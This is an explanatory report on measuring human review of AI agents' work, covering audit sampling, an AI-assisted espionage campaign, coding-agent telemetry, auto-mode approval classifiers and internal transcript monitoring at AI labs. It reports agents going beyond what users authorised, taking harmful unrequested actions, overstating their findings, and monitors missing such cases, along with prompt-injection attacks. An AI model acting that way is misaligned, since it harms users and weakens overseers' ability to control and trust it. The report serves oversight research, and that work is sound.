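A monthly average can hide large differences between days. Suppose a shop makes the same number of decisions every day, and a person reviews all of them except on three days when someone switches off the approval step. The unreviewed share is 10% for a 30-day month and 100% for those three days. Publishing the highest daily share alongside the average would show the difference.

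A company should start a new period whenever it changes the AI model or the approval threshold, so that the share doesn't combine decisions made before and after the change. It should count each decision in the period when the decision took effect. If it used the date of the customer's request instead, last month's share could keep changing as the company cleared its backlog.

### Sampling when the logs are incomplete

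The formula requires knowing rᵢ for every decision, but approval logs can be wrong and may leave out undisclosed human work. An auditor can't investigate all 9,000 of the shop's supposedly unreviewed decisions, but can pick 300 at random and look for human work in staff rosters, internal messages and contractors' invoices.

Suppose the auditor finds none. The true rate might still be above zero, because the sample could have missed the decisions that people worked on. If a fraction p of the decisions involved hidden human work, the chance that 300 random picks would include none of them is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 5% and solving gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with finding nothing:

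p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same limit for medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/n when n random checks find nothing. Here that is 3/300, or 1%, so up to about 90 of the shop's 9,000 decisions could have involved hidden human work. If people had secretly settled all 90, the unreviewed share by decision would be 89.1% instead of 90%. If the auditor had found one case in the 300, the upper bound would have been about 1.6%.

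Financial auditors already work this way. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, gives the example of an auditor who can tolerate a company breaking one of its own procedures 5% of the time. If 60 sampled items show no breaches, the auditor may conclude that the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% is acceptably low. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3/60 is 5%. Two or more breaches may make the risk unacceptable. Population size hardly matters unless the population is very small, so 300 checks are about as informative for a company with ten million decisions as for this shop.

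The bound covers only sampling error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The same question applies to the shop's audit. If the auditor's methods find hidden human work only half the time, the upper bound doubles to about 2%. Some records will also be missing, and the PCAOB standard says that an auditor who can't check an item should ordinarily count it as a breach. If the shop has lost the records for 12 of the 300 decisions, the auditor should therefore count all 12 as involving people, which makes the estimated rate 4%.

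An auditor who samples only from the records can't find items missing from them. To find unrecorded sales, the PCAOB standard suggests starting from shipping documents. An auditor at the shop could start from the bank's list of payments and, for refusals, from customers' messages.

The checks must also be independent. An auditor might save time by picking 30 customers and checking ten decisions for each. But if the shop uses hidden staff for some customers and not for others, the ten checks for each customer will all have the same result. The auditor then has 30 independent checks instead of 300, and the upper bound is about 10%. Chatrath and colleagues therefore require calculations to account for such groupings, whether by customer, patient or site.

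### Rare decisions with high stakes

A random sample of all decisions is nearly useless for checking rare kinds of decision. Suppose 20 of the 9,000 unreviewed decisions closed a customer's account for suspected fraud. A sample of 300 has about an even chance of including none of them. People could have secretly made all 20, and the shop's claim that at most 1% of the decisions involved hidden work would still be correct, because 1% of 9,000 is 90.

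Since there are only 20 account closures, the auditor should check every one. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should individually examine any items for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk, and keep those items out of the sample. The auditor then estimates the rate for the rest and combines the two results. If there were 5,000 closures, the auditor would need a separate random sample of them, because the upper bound depends on how many closures are checked. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, applies the rule of three to subgroups such as age groups in the same way.

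The same method works for a company that claims a person approves all its high-stakes decisions. If an auditor checks 60 of these decisions at random and finds real approvals for all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that people approved at least 95% of the total. That may not be good enough for decisions that could ruin someone, and the auditor would then need to take a larger sample or check every decision.

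### How much of an espionage campaign AI carried out

A widely reported figure from November 2025 depends heavily on the choice of unit. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to target roughly thirty organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases.

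Anthropic states the AI's share in several ways. In its full report, it says that the AI executed "approximately 80 to 90 percent of all tactical work independently" and estimates human engagement at "10 to 20 percent of total effort". In its web announcement, it says that AI performed "80-90% of the campaign", with people involved at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". These percentages are shares of three different totals. Tactical work, for instance, excludes strategy, which people still handled.

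None of these percentages is the share of decisions made without human review. Anthropic inferred them from the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, and did not publish a count of decisions. A day after the announcement, it corrected the AI's tempo from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

The unreviewed share would depend on the unit:

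- **Requests.** If one campaign took 2,000 requests and people approved six of them, the share would be 99.7%.
- **Major decisions.** People chose the targets, approved each major escalation and decided which stolen data to take. If only these count, the share is close to zero.
- **Every commitment.** People authorised access to particularly sensitive systems, which implies that the AI entered others without asking. If each entry counts as a decision, as its victims might insist, the share could be high again.

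Anthropic also gives working times for two stages. In one, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, the AI worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People supplied between 1% and 14% of the working time, depending on where the actual times fell within these ranges.

Critics have argued that the headline figure leaves out human work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, acknowledged much of this in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. People had to build the framework that directed the AI, which Klein called the hardest part and "human intensive". If building it took 600 hours, that would be 20 hours for each of the thirty targets, far more than the minutes people spent on approvals. CyberScoop also counted at least four steps where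 a person checked the AI's output or sent it back to work. The AI often overstated its findings, and Anthropic says the attackers had to validate all the results the AI claimed.

In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa doubted the 90% figure and called the operation a hybrid in which the AI did the technical work while "humans supervised critical decisions". Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, thought the attacks were trivial but found it alarming how far the AI had coordinated them by itself.

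Mitrokotsa's description is close to Anthropic's own, so part of this dispute is about what to count. The rest is hard to settle because, as Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, pointed out, outsiders don't know how often people had to intervene. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared technical evidence privately with partners, which may help them recognise the attackers but doesn't let the public check the percentage.

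An AI can do more than 80% of the work under close human direction or with only a handful of human approvals. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) describes a later case, in which a single operator breached nine Mexican government agencies and investigators recovered the operator's records. The operator wrote 1,088 prompts, and the AI executed 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. If each prompt and each command counts as one piece of work, the AI did 83% of it. That is within Anthropic's range of 80 to 90%, yet this operator stepped in about once every five commands, or 32 times a session on average.

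### Minutes, interventions and gaps

Some measures, such as human minutes per decision, don't count reviewed decisions. If the shop's manager spends three seconds on each of the 900 clicks and six minutes on each of the 100 proper reviews, the total is 10 hours and 45 minutes, or just under four seconds per decision across all 10,000.

This measure can include work that an approval log misses. If the shop also pays contractors for 500 hours of unacknowledged work a month, the figure rises from four seconds to about three minutes, and an auditor can find those hours in the payroll. A staffing ratio, such as the number of driverless cars per remote assistant, is a cruder version of this measure. But counting minutes doesn't reveal whether people acted before or after a decision took effect. The manager could spend the same 10 hours and 45 minutes answering complaints about refunds that the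 agents had already refused. The shop also can't assume that reviewing everything would take six minutes per decision. As Chatrath and colleagues note, effort varies between cases, and the ones that a company selects for review may be unusually difficult.

Another option is to count interventions per unit of work. If the manager changes or rejects 15 decisions in the month, the rate is 1.5 per 1,000. This shows how often people alter what the AI does, but a low rate could mean either that the agents rarely make mistakes or that the manager has stopped looking for them. The unreviewed share separates these cases better because it counts a decision as reviewed even when the manager examines it and leaves it unchanged.

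Measuring the time between interventions comes from research on robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measured a robot's autonomy by its "neglect time", roughly how long it can work usefully before it needs a person again. They also measured how much of the user's attention instructing it takes. A robot that needs one minute of instruction after every nine minutes alone takes up a tenth of a person's attention, so one person could in principle run ten of them. This helps in planning how many agents a person can supervise. Klein similarly estimated that the work in the espionage campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

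As a measure of human involvement, the average gap between interventions depends heavily on what counts as an intervention. The shop's agents run for 720 hours in a 30-day month. If only the 15 changes and rejections count, the average gap is two days. If all 1,000 approvals count, it is 43 minutes. How much the AI does in that time depends on its speed. An agent that makes two requests per second makes more than 5,000 in 43 minutes.

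Long gaps may also include idle time. An agent that stops at six in the evening to wait for an approval and gets it at nine the next morning has gone fifteen hours without human contact but has done no work. Counting only the agent's active time would fix this. This correction could matter for the espionage campaign, because Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly operated from nine to six and took weekends off.

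## What usage logs show about supervision of AI agents

Calculating an unreviewed share requires a record of what people approved. Coding agents can produce this record automatically, because the software that runs the agent also displays its permission requests and logs the user's answers. Anthropic has published several analyses of these records, called telemetry, from its own products. The analyses provide useful evidence of how often people stop an agent or let it run, but much less evidence of whether anyone read what they approved.

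### From events to metrics

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in turns. The user types a request, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands. The turn ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, the product can link each request to every action that followed, and it times the wait for permission separately from the action. It also logs whether each permission request was accepted or rejected and the source of that decision, which may be the user, a saved setting or a hook (a script that runs automatically). Logs from Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, also separate the actions a user approved from those that started under existing permissions.

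| What the log records | Metric | What the metric leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to permission prompts | Approval rate: prompts approved, out of prompts shown | Whether the proposals were good or the user was careless |
| The permission setting | Auto-approval rate: sessions that need no manual approval, out of all sessions | Whether the user was watching |
| The user stops the agent | Interrupt rate: interrupted turns, out of all turns | Whether the agent had made a mistake |
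| The agent stops to ask something | Clarification rate: turns that end in a question, out of all turns | Whether the question was worth asking |
| Start and end of each turn | Turn duration | Whether the work was hard or just slow |
| Requests and actions | Actions per request | Whether the actions mattered |

The source of each decision is the most useful of these details. Suppose a developer at the shop asks the agent to fix the returns page, and the agent takes 20 actions. Saved settings allow 15 of them, and the developer approves the other five. The log shows 20 acceptances, but the unreviewed share by action is 75%. The waiting times are weak evidence of how carefully the developer checked the other five, because a two-minute wait could mean careful reading or time away from the desk.

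### How long agents run

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents in use drew on two sources. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. The sample covered thousands of customers, but the researchers could examine each call only in isolation. The second was Claude Code, where they could follow whole sessions, nearly all of them for programming.

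The software measures turn lengths directly. Privacy rules prevented people from reading the records, so the researchers had Claude read them and classify anything that required judgment, such as how complex a task was or whether a human was involved. They checked the classifications against internal data where they could.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly, without jumping when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that better models weren't the only cause, and that users were also coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work.

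The figure then fell somewhat after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that the mix of sessions changed because of these new users and because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Such a change can lower an average or a percentile even if no individual user gives the agent less freedom.

The lengths of these turns and the time horizons published by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measure different things. A turn's length is how long the agent ran, while a time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a human would need. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th-percentile turn was about 42 minutes when Anthropic made the comparison. An agent might take 15 minutes to finish a task that would take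 a person five hours, or spend 42 minutes on an easy one because the tests are slow. Anthropic also offers a mode that generates text 2.5 times as fast, which would cut a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text to 18 minutes without changing what the model can do.

The conditions differ too. METR's tests involve no human help and no real consequences, whereas a working agent stops to ask questions and users interrupt it. Anthropic may well be right that models could handle more independence than people give them, but the difference between five hours and 42 minutes doesn't measure how much more.

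### Approving less and interrupting more

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. The more experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise as they gain experience. Beginners who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that requiring a human to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, so regulators should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

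Anthropic acknowledges two other explanations. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and they may auto-approve more because manual approval was the default and it takes time to find the setting. The data also compare different people. They cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

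Even if people shift from approving to watching, the policy conclusion may not apply to other work. Programmers can test code before they release it and undo most changes, but stopping an agent after it has issued a refund doesn't bring the money back. And with a 9% interrupt rate, the log doesn't show whether users were watching during the other 91% of turns.

Users don't always interrupt Claude Code to correct it. Their most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or make a correction. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Claude Code also stops itself to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between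 approaches (35%), and only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask needless questions or fail to stop when it should.

### Human involvement in API calls

Claude judged that 80% of tool calls in the API sample came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval. It judged that 73% had a human in the loop "in some way" and that 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

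The share of calls that nobody reviewed beforehand is probably well above the 27% classified as having no human involvement. A person can be involved in some way without having reviewed the action first, and the classifier's known mistakes mostly overstated human involvement. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds.

Even 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls in this sample alone. The average could be 73% whether people approved all of those calls or none of them.

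People were less involved in harder tasks. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who delegate more.

### Who makes the decisions in a coding session

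Counting tool calls gives reading a file the same weight as choosing what to build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to counting decisions. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, and what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run).

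Each request set off about ten actions on average, or about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. In a typical session, a request set off about five actions if the user was a novice in the subject and 12 if the user was an expert. A long run without human input may therefore mean that the user knew what to ask for.

These percentages also don't show how many decisions a person reviewed, since the user may have examined and approved a decision Claude made. The results depend on which choices the classifier labels as meaningful. Anthropic checked some labels against telemetry and found that over 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code did contain code changes. Telemetry doesn't record who chose an approach, so the attribution of decisions depends on a model's interpretation of the transcript.

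### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, the figure had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Both posts treat the number as a sign of approval fatigue, but a high acceptance rate, like a low intervention rate, is equally consistent with an agent that rarely makes mistakes.

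Let *p* be the fraction of proposals that are faulty and *d* the detection rate, the fraction of faulty proposals that users catch. If users never reject a good proposal, then:

approval rate = 1 − *pd*

Many combinations of fault rate and detection rate give the same approval rate. Suppose 3% of proposals are faulty and users catch them all. The approval rate is 97%, and users approve no faulty proposals. Now suppose 20% are faulty and users catch only 15% of those. The approval rate is still 97%, but users approve 170 faulty proposals out of every 1,000 submitted.

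Separating the two requires other evidence. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so they are evidently willing to refuse. But plans involve matters of preference, so people might reject them more often than permission prompts even if they read both with equal care.

More convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks for a research vendor. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Better proposals can't explain the difference, because every tester saw a dangerous one. The testers may have been less careful than people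 working on real projects because none of their own code was at stake, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them.

The approval rate also omits actions for which the software showed no prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. If those sessions averaged as many actions as the others and stayed in that mode, at least 25% of actions had no prior review.

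### What replaced the prompts

Anthropic responded by having a model do most of the approving. In *auto mode*, the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans since 14 August 2026, some actions run immediately, including reading files and editing files within the project, where the user can review the changes later. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier. It receives the user's messages and the proposed command, but not the agent's reasons, so those reasons can't influence its decision. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no judgment, and anything it flags gets a slower second check. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

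In the engineering post, Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its staff. In a separate test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic describes auto mode as an improvement for people who had switched the prompts off, and "arguably a regression" for anyone who reads each one carefully.

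The tester study suggests that few people are so careful. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took a harmful action that had severe consequences and that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

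In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that the classifier was better than constantly asking people to click, but noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison was more doubtful about protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempted attacks had succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but Willison wanted more independent confirmation of that result.

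OpenAI has made a similar change to Codex, its coding agent. In OpenAI's example, manual approval would have interrupted the user for 720 actions. An automatic reviewer rejected seven of them. The agent found a safer path in four of those cases and stopped for the user in the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. OpenAI says the ratio depends on the work and the settings.

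Changes like these greatly affect any measure of human involvement. Across all Claude Code usage, the agent works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. That increase comes from a change in settings, so it isn't evidence of whether the model became more capable. The share of actions that no person reviews must also rise, even if fewer dangerous commands get through, because a classifier reviews actions in place of a person.

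### Automation and augmentation in the Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index, a recurring report on Claude usage, measures how much of their work people delegate to Claude. The January edition (Anthropic, 2026) classifies conversations into five types of interaction and groups these into automation and augmentation. In augmentation, the user learns something, develops a piece of work with Claude or gets feedback on it. Automation includes *directive* conversations, in which Claude completes a task with minimal back-and-forth, and *feedback loops*, such as when a user asks for an edited email and then for a more casual version.

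On the Claude.ai chatbot, automation rose from 41% of conversations in January 2025 to 49% in August, then fell to 45% in November, when augmentation was 52%. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory, may have encouraged collaboration in the autumn. Most use through the API was automated. These figures each come from a short sample. The March edition, for instance, covered data from 5 to 12 February (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic has since started sampling continuously.

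In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) also scored how much Claude decided on its own, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). This autonomy is different from automation. "Translate this document" is a directive request, so it counts as automation, but translations get some of the lowest autonomy scores because the original text largely determines the answer. Games, apps and presentations score high because they leave many choices open. Building a game with Claude over 30 messages would be augmentation with a good deal of autonomy.

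Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more of the work in the same kinds of task. The choice of model explains only part of the difference, which was still 0.26 points among conversations that used Sonnet. An average of ordered grades is hard to interpret, but the difference is also clear in people's behaviour. The median blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, compared with a single prompt in Claude Code.

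Neither measure covers review. Someone who gets a blog post from a single prompt may publish it unread or spend an hour checking it, and the Index would classify both sessions the same way.

### A quarter of a million conversations

Shao and colleagues graded 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026 on the Human Agency Scale. The human led and the AI assisted (H4) in 72% of conversations, while the AI worked alone or with minimal human input (H1 and H2) in 18.2%. The combined H1 and H2 share ranged from 4.9% for personal medical guidance to 58.7% for making presentations.

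It also looks far too low compared with the Economic Index, which had classed 45% of Claude.ai conversations as automated six months earlier. Behaviour may have changed, but the different definitions alone could explain much of the gap. If someone asks for an email and then has Claude make it more casual, the Index classes that as automation, but a grader using the Human Agency Scale could reasonably say that the person is leading.

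The study also examined what people did with Claude's answers. As the stakes of the task rose, the share of users who took the output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. Substantial reworking peaked at 60% for consequential tasks, such as a delicate email to a client, and dropped to 52% for high-stakes ones, such as a regulatory filing, where more users only asked for explanations. Shao and colleagues worry that oversight weakens where it matters most. But these users may have made their changes later, outside the chat, where the logs wouldn't record them.

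These percentages may be unreliable, partly because the researchers couldn't check the labels against the original chats, which Anthropic kept private. They developed the instructions for each label on ten conversations from a public dataset. The classifier's labels initially matched theirs 56% of the time, and they revised the wording until all ten matched. Even a perfect result on ten new conversations would be consistent with an error rate of up to 26%, and the match on these ten is weaker evidence because the instructions had been revised to fit them. The researchers then ran the classifier on another 10,000 public conversations, but only to see whether the labels varied enough to be useful.

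The other reason is that the study excluded Claude Code and Cowork. A chatbot waits for a person after every reply, so a person is likely to lead. The 72% figure therefore can't be used as an estimate for agents that run for 40 minutes between messages.

### What a model provider cannot see

If a shop's refund agent runs on Claude and a clerk approves refunds in the shop's own payment system, Anthropic never sees the approvals, so the refunds look autonomous. A classifier may also make the opposite error, counting a customer as the human involved because their complaint appears in the conversation, although the customer supervises nothing. This can happen because, as Anthropic explains in its February study, many transcripts contain something a human wrote even when that human isn't directing the agent. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

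Anthropic cannot reliably link a customer's API requests into a session, and judging each call in isolation can also misrepresent how much supervision the agent had. If a manager checked a list of 300 refunds before the agent began paying them, each payment would still look unsupervised by itself. Conversely, a person may have approved one harmless lookup in a long sequence that ends with the agent closing someone's account. The lookup would look supervised even if no one reviewed the closure.

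Sampling by call also gives long workflows more weight. If one supervised coding session makes 90 calls and ten unsupervised refund agents make one call each, a human is involved in 90% of the calls but only one of the eleven deployments. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample, so the overall figure for human involvement largely reflects programmers' use of agents.

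Some of the logged activity may not be real. Anthropic can't tell whether an agent's financial trades go through or are part of a simulation, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were security tests. The privacy system also removes any cluster of tasks that too few customers perform, so real but rare uses can be missing from the published clusters. A dangerous deployment at a single company would not appear in them.

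The studies of Claude Code cover only interactive sessions. Developers can also run the agent from a script, with nobody at the keyboard. Anthropic says that these scripted runs make up a substantial share of activity and that it has not yet developed a way to measure them. The published figures on turns, approvals and interruptions therefore leave out the sessions in which people are likely to be least involved.

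## Human direction and review inside AI companies

The companies that make AI agents also use them for their own research and development (R&D). In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, according to company figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite. Published figures also show that AI writes over 90% of the code there and leads 26% of the work, while people on the safety side read at most about one in a million of the agents' transcripts. These figures are compatible because each counts something different, and none measures the share of work that goes unreviewed.

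### How Anthropic built its automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside measurements of how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, connects the release to a call days earlier by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. To do that, companies would need to calculate their figures in the same way.

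The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents. Anthropic then sorted the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories, from broad to narrow, with 378 at the narrowest level. Claude investigated how each kind of task gets done and how much AI contributes, and a separate copy of Claude rated the result on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

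By these ratings, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at "collaborates" or above, and no part that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. That leaves at least 64% at "collaborates", where people still direct the AI closely.

The rise from under 1% to 26% may look more sudden than the change in people's daily work, because the share counts only tasks that reach the "leads" level. If many tasks were just short of that level in the spring, a modest improvement in the model would have moved them all past it within a few months. The February comparison also depends on the list of tasks. If Anthropic applied its July tree to February, it would miss any tasks that people did in February but had stopped doing by July. Epoch AI expects some tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues, to disappear as AI takes over, because AI systems may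 have other ways to communicate.

The meaning of 26% also depends on the weights. It would be about 3,900 of the 15,000 sampled tasks if every task counts equally, or about 98 of the 378 finest categories if every category does. These could describe quite different companies, since fixing small bugs might be a category with thousands of tasks, while planning a large training run might have only a few.

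The index can't be used to calculate what share of the work goes unreviewed. People are supposed to approve the outputs of tasks that AI leads, but the ratings don't distinguish an engineer who studies the output from one who just clicks "merge".

### Claude as the rater of Claude's work

Using Claude as the rater makes it practical to grade thousands of tasks. It is sensible to have one copy investigate and another rate, because the second copy hasn't just built the case for a particular grade. The two copies may still make the same mistakes. Pistillo and colleagues raise a similar concern that AI monitors may miss the same problems as the agents they watch.

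The bias could go in either direction. A rater working from records could give AI too much credit, because an agent leaves a record of every command, while a researcher who changes the plan after a conversation may leave none. But when Claude classified API calls for Anthropic's February study, its known mistakes mostly overstated human involvement. Similar errors here would make the 26% figure too low.

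The boundary between "collaborates" and "leads" matters most because the headline figure depends on it. If 64% of the work is rated "collaborates", and Claude's only mistake is to rate one in ten genuine "collaborates" tasks as "leads", then AI would actually lead about 19% of the work instead of 26%. The February result is some evidence against an error that large. If much of the work was already at "collaborates" by then, misrating a tenth of it as "leads" would have raised the February figure well above 1%.

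Anthropic could check Claude's ratings with little effort by having its researchers rate a few hundred randomly chosen tasks without seeing those ratings, then publishing how often the two agree. A model from another company could rate the same tasks. People's ratings would also be imperfect because the rubric is so subjective, but a consistent difference would at least show the direction of any bias in Claude's ratings.

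### How many transcripts people read

Anthropic also has AI monitors that go through the transcripts of its agents' work afterwards and flag anything that looks harmful. The company doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues derive it from figures that the company does publish:

1. The monitors flag one to two transcripts in every thousand.
2. They flag about 100,000 transcripts a week.
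3. The weekly total is therefore between 100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million and 100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million.
4. People read about 50 transcripts a week. That is 0.0001% of 50 million, or 0.00005% of 100 million.

People read between one in a million and one in two million transcripts, and only one in 2,000 of those that are flagged. Automated filters pick out the highest-priority transcripts, and AI summarises them before a person looks at them.

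This review happens after the fact, so it doesn't change the unreviewed share. A tiny review rate isn't necessarily bad, because if the monitors rank transcripts well, reading the 50 most worrying ones is more useful than reading 50,000 at random. But when a monitor misses a problem, the transcript never reaches a person, and reading the top 50 gives no estimate of how often that happens. A random sample would, but 50 transcripts are too few to measure rare problems. If people read 50 random transcripts and found nothing wrong, then by the rule of three, up to 6% of transcripts could still have a problem, which is at least three million a week.

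The rate also leaves out most of the reviewing that people at Anthropic do, because it covers only dedicated safety review on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists reviews of pull requests (proposed changes to code) separately from this monitoring, as one of the measures that can block something before it happens. An engineer who reads a proposed change reviews the agent's work without opening its transcript.

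There is evidence that people at AI companies do a lot of review. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the constraint on Anthropic's progress. This is compatible with people reviewing only one transcript in a million, because code review and transcript review are separate and catch different problems. A code reviewer may notice a bug that a safety monitor would ignore, but would not notice that an agent had used someone else's password before submitting good code.

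Some code review is automated. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they can be merged into the codebase. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past incidents at claude.ai and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. A figure for "reviewed code" therefore needs to distinguish changes that a person read from changes that only Claude read.

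Another automated check at Anthropic examines agents' actions before they happen and can block or alter them. IT之家 reported that in August 2026 the check blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions, or one in 47,000. The block rate depends heavily on what a system checks for and what it counts. The classifier in auto mode blocked 0.4% of staff's tool calls, nearly 200 times the rate of the other check.

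Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's reporting that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding transcripts went to people for review, which is 10 to 200 times Anthropic's rate. The two rates are not comparable enough to show that OpenAI is more careful. OpenAI's figure comes from March 2026, five months before Anthropic's, and covers most, but not all, of the places where the company uses coding agents. It also counts transcripts escalated for review, and people may not have read all of those.

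The five months matter because the number of transcripts can grow much faster than the number of reviewers. If a team keeps reading 50 transcripts a week while the number its agents produce doubles, the percentage it reviews halves. Companies should therefore publish the number of transcripts read and the total, as well as the percentage.

### Why code and agent-days don't show who decides

AI companies publish how much AI produces more often than how much people direct or review its work. At Anthropic, Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits of percent before February 2025, more than 80% by May 2026 and more than 90% by November.

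A count of lines shows who wrote the code, but someone else may have made the decisions. An engineer can specify a function in full detail and have Claude type it, in which case AI wrote all of the code and made almost none of the decisions. An agent could also choose which of two experiments to run by changing one number in a settings file, which would barely change the count.

The amount of code merged is a similarly flawed measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality. If engineers spend as many hours reviewing code as they did in 2024, each line now gets, on average, an eighth as much of their review time. Anthropic would need to publish review hours to show whether review per line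 has fallen this much.

OpenAI publishes a different ratio. In November 2026, its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. A researcher could reach this ratio by closely directing six agents or by leaving them to run overnight. Time also measures effort poorly when agents can run side by side. OpenAI used around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 110,000 eight-hour workdays, yet a single human decision to attempt the problem could have started all of this work.

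The same project shows how little of the agents' output people can read. The agents generated 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. People could trust the result without reading it all because a computer checked the proof. Most AI research has no such check. For example, it may take months to discover that a decision about which training data to use was wrong.

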